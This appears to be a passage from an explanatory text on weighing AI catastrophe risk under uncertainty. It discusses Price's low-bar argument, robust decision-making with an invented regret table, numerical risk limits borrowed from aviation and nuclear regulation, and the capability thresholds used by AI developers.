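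*AI Safety* (2024) gives an argument that safety measures could do harm. In its analogy, a climber is certain to fall at some point. Chalk improves her grip and lets her climb higher, which makes the eventual fall worse. In the same way, fixing an AI's early faults might postpone the first serious failure until the system is much more powerful.

The conclusion follows if the fall is certain, which is a strong assumption. Suppose chalk cuts the chance of a fall from 50% to 10%. It reduces the expected harm as long as the higher fall is less than five times as bad. For AI, nobody has good estimates of how much a safety measure lowers the chance of a failure or how much worse it makes one. The argument is therefore a reason to check what a safety measure makes possible, but it doesn't show that such measures usually backfire.

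Cluelessness also doesn't favour doing nothing, because leaving AI companies alone has uncertain effects too. Someone who can't tell whether a safety programme helps can't tell whether cancelling it would help either. The doubt is also stronger for some actions than for others. Research that makes AI more useful as well as safer could clearly speed up development, whereas a plan for shutting down a misbehaving system is much less likely to.

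### Big bang, low bar

Some people think that the size of a possible disaster can justify precautions even when its probability is very uncertain. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. This simple version of the argument grew out of a 2023 paper with Matthew Connolly. Price's main target was a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He thinks dismissing the concern requires a much stronger case than continuing to discuss it, because wrongly dismissing the danger would do much more harm than discussing it unnecessarily.

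Price takes the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI. It is unclear what would count as a flight in the case of AI. Airlines make more than 36 million flights a year, so people accept about three serious accidents annually, but humanity could not recover from even one extinction. If the limit fell in proportion to the number of people at risk, and a typical flight carried 100 people, the limit for eight billion people would be about one in 800 trillion. Nobody could show that a new technology is that safe, because the chance of a mistake in the safety argument would be far larger.

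Price considers the objection that his principle would forbid almost anything if someone claimed that the disaster would be big enough. He replies that decision-makers have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, and that the probabilities claimed for AI disaster are "very far from tiny". This answers the comparison with Pascal's mugging, but the argument again depends on the disputed estimates.

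The principle is much easier to defend as a rule about what to investigate. Studying a possible extinction risk takes few resources, so it can be worthwhile even if the risk is probably close to zero. Stopping a technology may mean giving up a great deal, and without AI humanity might also be more exposed to pandemics or other disasters. The same low bar for taking dangers seriously applies to those possibilities, so the principle alone isn't enough to decide between building AI and stopping.

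### Robust decision-making

Robust decision-making lets analysts compare plans without first assigning probabilities. They test each plan in many possible futures, look for the conditions under which it fails, and try to improve it. They often measure a plan's regret, which is how much worse it does in a given future than the best plan for that future.

The table gives an invented example with scores out of 10. In the third plan, a government tests each new AI system and prepares to halt development if a test reveals danger.

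| Plan | AI soon, alignment easy | AI soon, alignment hard | AI late, alignment easy | AI late, alignment hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 10 | 1 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Stop now | 4 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Test and prepare to halt | 8 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

The third plan looks robust because it is never far behind the best one. Suppose the analysts then add a future in which the AI is dangerous and the tests miss it. Carrying on and testing both score 1 there, while stopping now scores 6, so the testing plan's largest regret rises to 5, the same as for carrying on. The government learns that its plan depends heavily on how well the tests work, without having to estimate how likely AI is to be dangerous.

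The method still requires judgement. If analysts run 1,000 futures and choose the plan that does well in most of them, they have in effect given each future the same weight. Someone who included 900 versions of slow AI progress and 100 of fast progress would favour plans suited to slow progress. Comparing plans by their largest regret avoids this weighting, but one far-fetched future can then determine the choice. Analysts still have to decide which futures are plausible enough to include, which is a rough judgement of probability.

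### Risk limits and capability thresholds

Regulators of some dangerous technologies set numerical limits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one accident that damages a reactor's core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. American and European aviation rules require manufacturers to show that any failure likely to destroy an airliner would happen less than about once per billion flight hours.

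Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the risk of a crash from the failure rates of its parts. If a crash requires two independent systems to fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, they will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. The calculation is wrong if one fault can disable both, but engineers can look for shared faults and learn from accidents. AI developers have no comparable list of parts with known failure rates.

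A numerical limit also gives little protection if the estimate behind it is wrong. Price recalls that NASA's managers aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 space shuttle launches, while its engineers estimated the risk at about one in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the cyber thresholds of three companies, in versions published between April 2025 and February 2026:

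- OpenAI's "Critical" level includes AI that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.
- Google DeepMind's threshold concerns the extra harm that attackers could cause with an AI's help, but it describes the amount only as "severe".
- Anthropic had no cyber threshold, having dropped the category in February 2026.

Before releasing a model, companies can test its capabilities without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. But capability is only a stand-in for risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that capability thresholds often neglect outside conditions, such as who the attackers are. The same model can be more dangerous if its developer releases it for anyone to copy and modify than if only a few trusted customers can use it.

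The frameworks rarely specify how much risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes existing thresholds as largely qualitative, based on capability, or both. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 0% on expressing its risk tolerance in numbers. That framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but didn't specify what probability of such harm would be too high.

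Anterola and colleagues propose converting capability thresholds for cyber attacks into expected yearly harm:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

For example, 1,000 attempts a year with a 2% chance of success and $10 million of damage per success give an expected harm of $200 million a year. If AI doubles the attempts and raises the chance of success to 3%, the expected harm becomes $600 million, so AI adds $400 million a year. A regulator could set a limit on that added harm and apply it to every company.

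The inputs are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI increased that harm by 1%, it would add $5 billion a year on the central estimate, with a range of $1 billion to $10 billion. Every figure in that range exceeds a limit of $500 million, but a limit of $4 billion falls inside the range, so the estimate would not show whether the added harm exceeds it. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to support any numerical limit.
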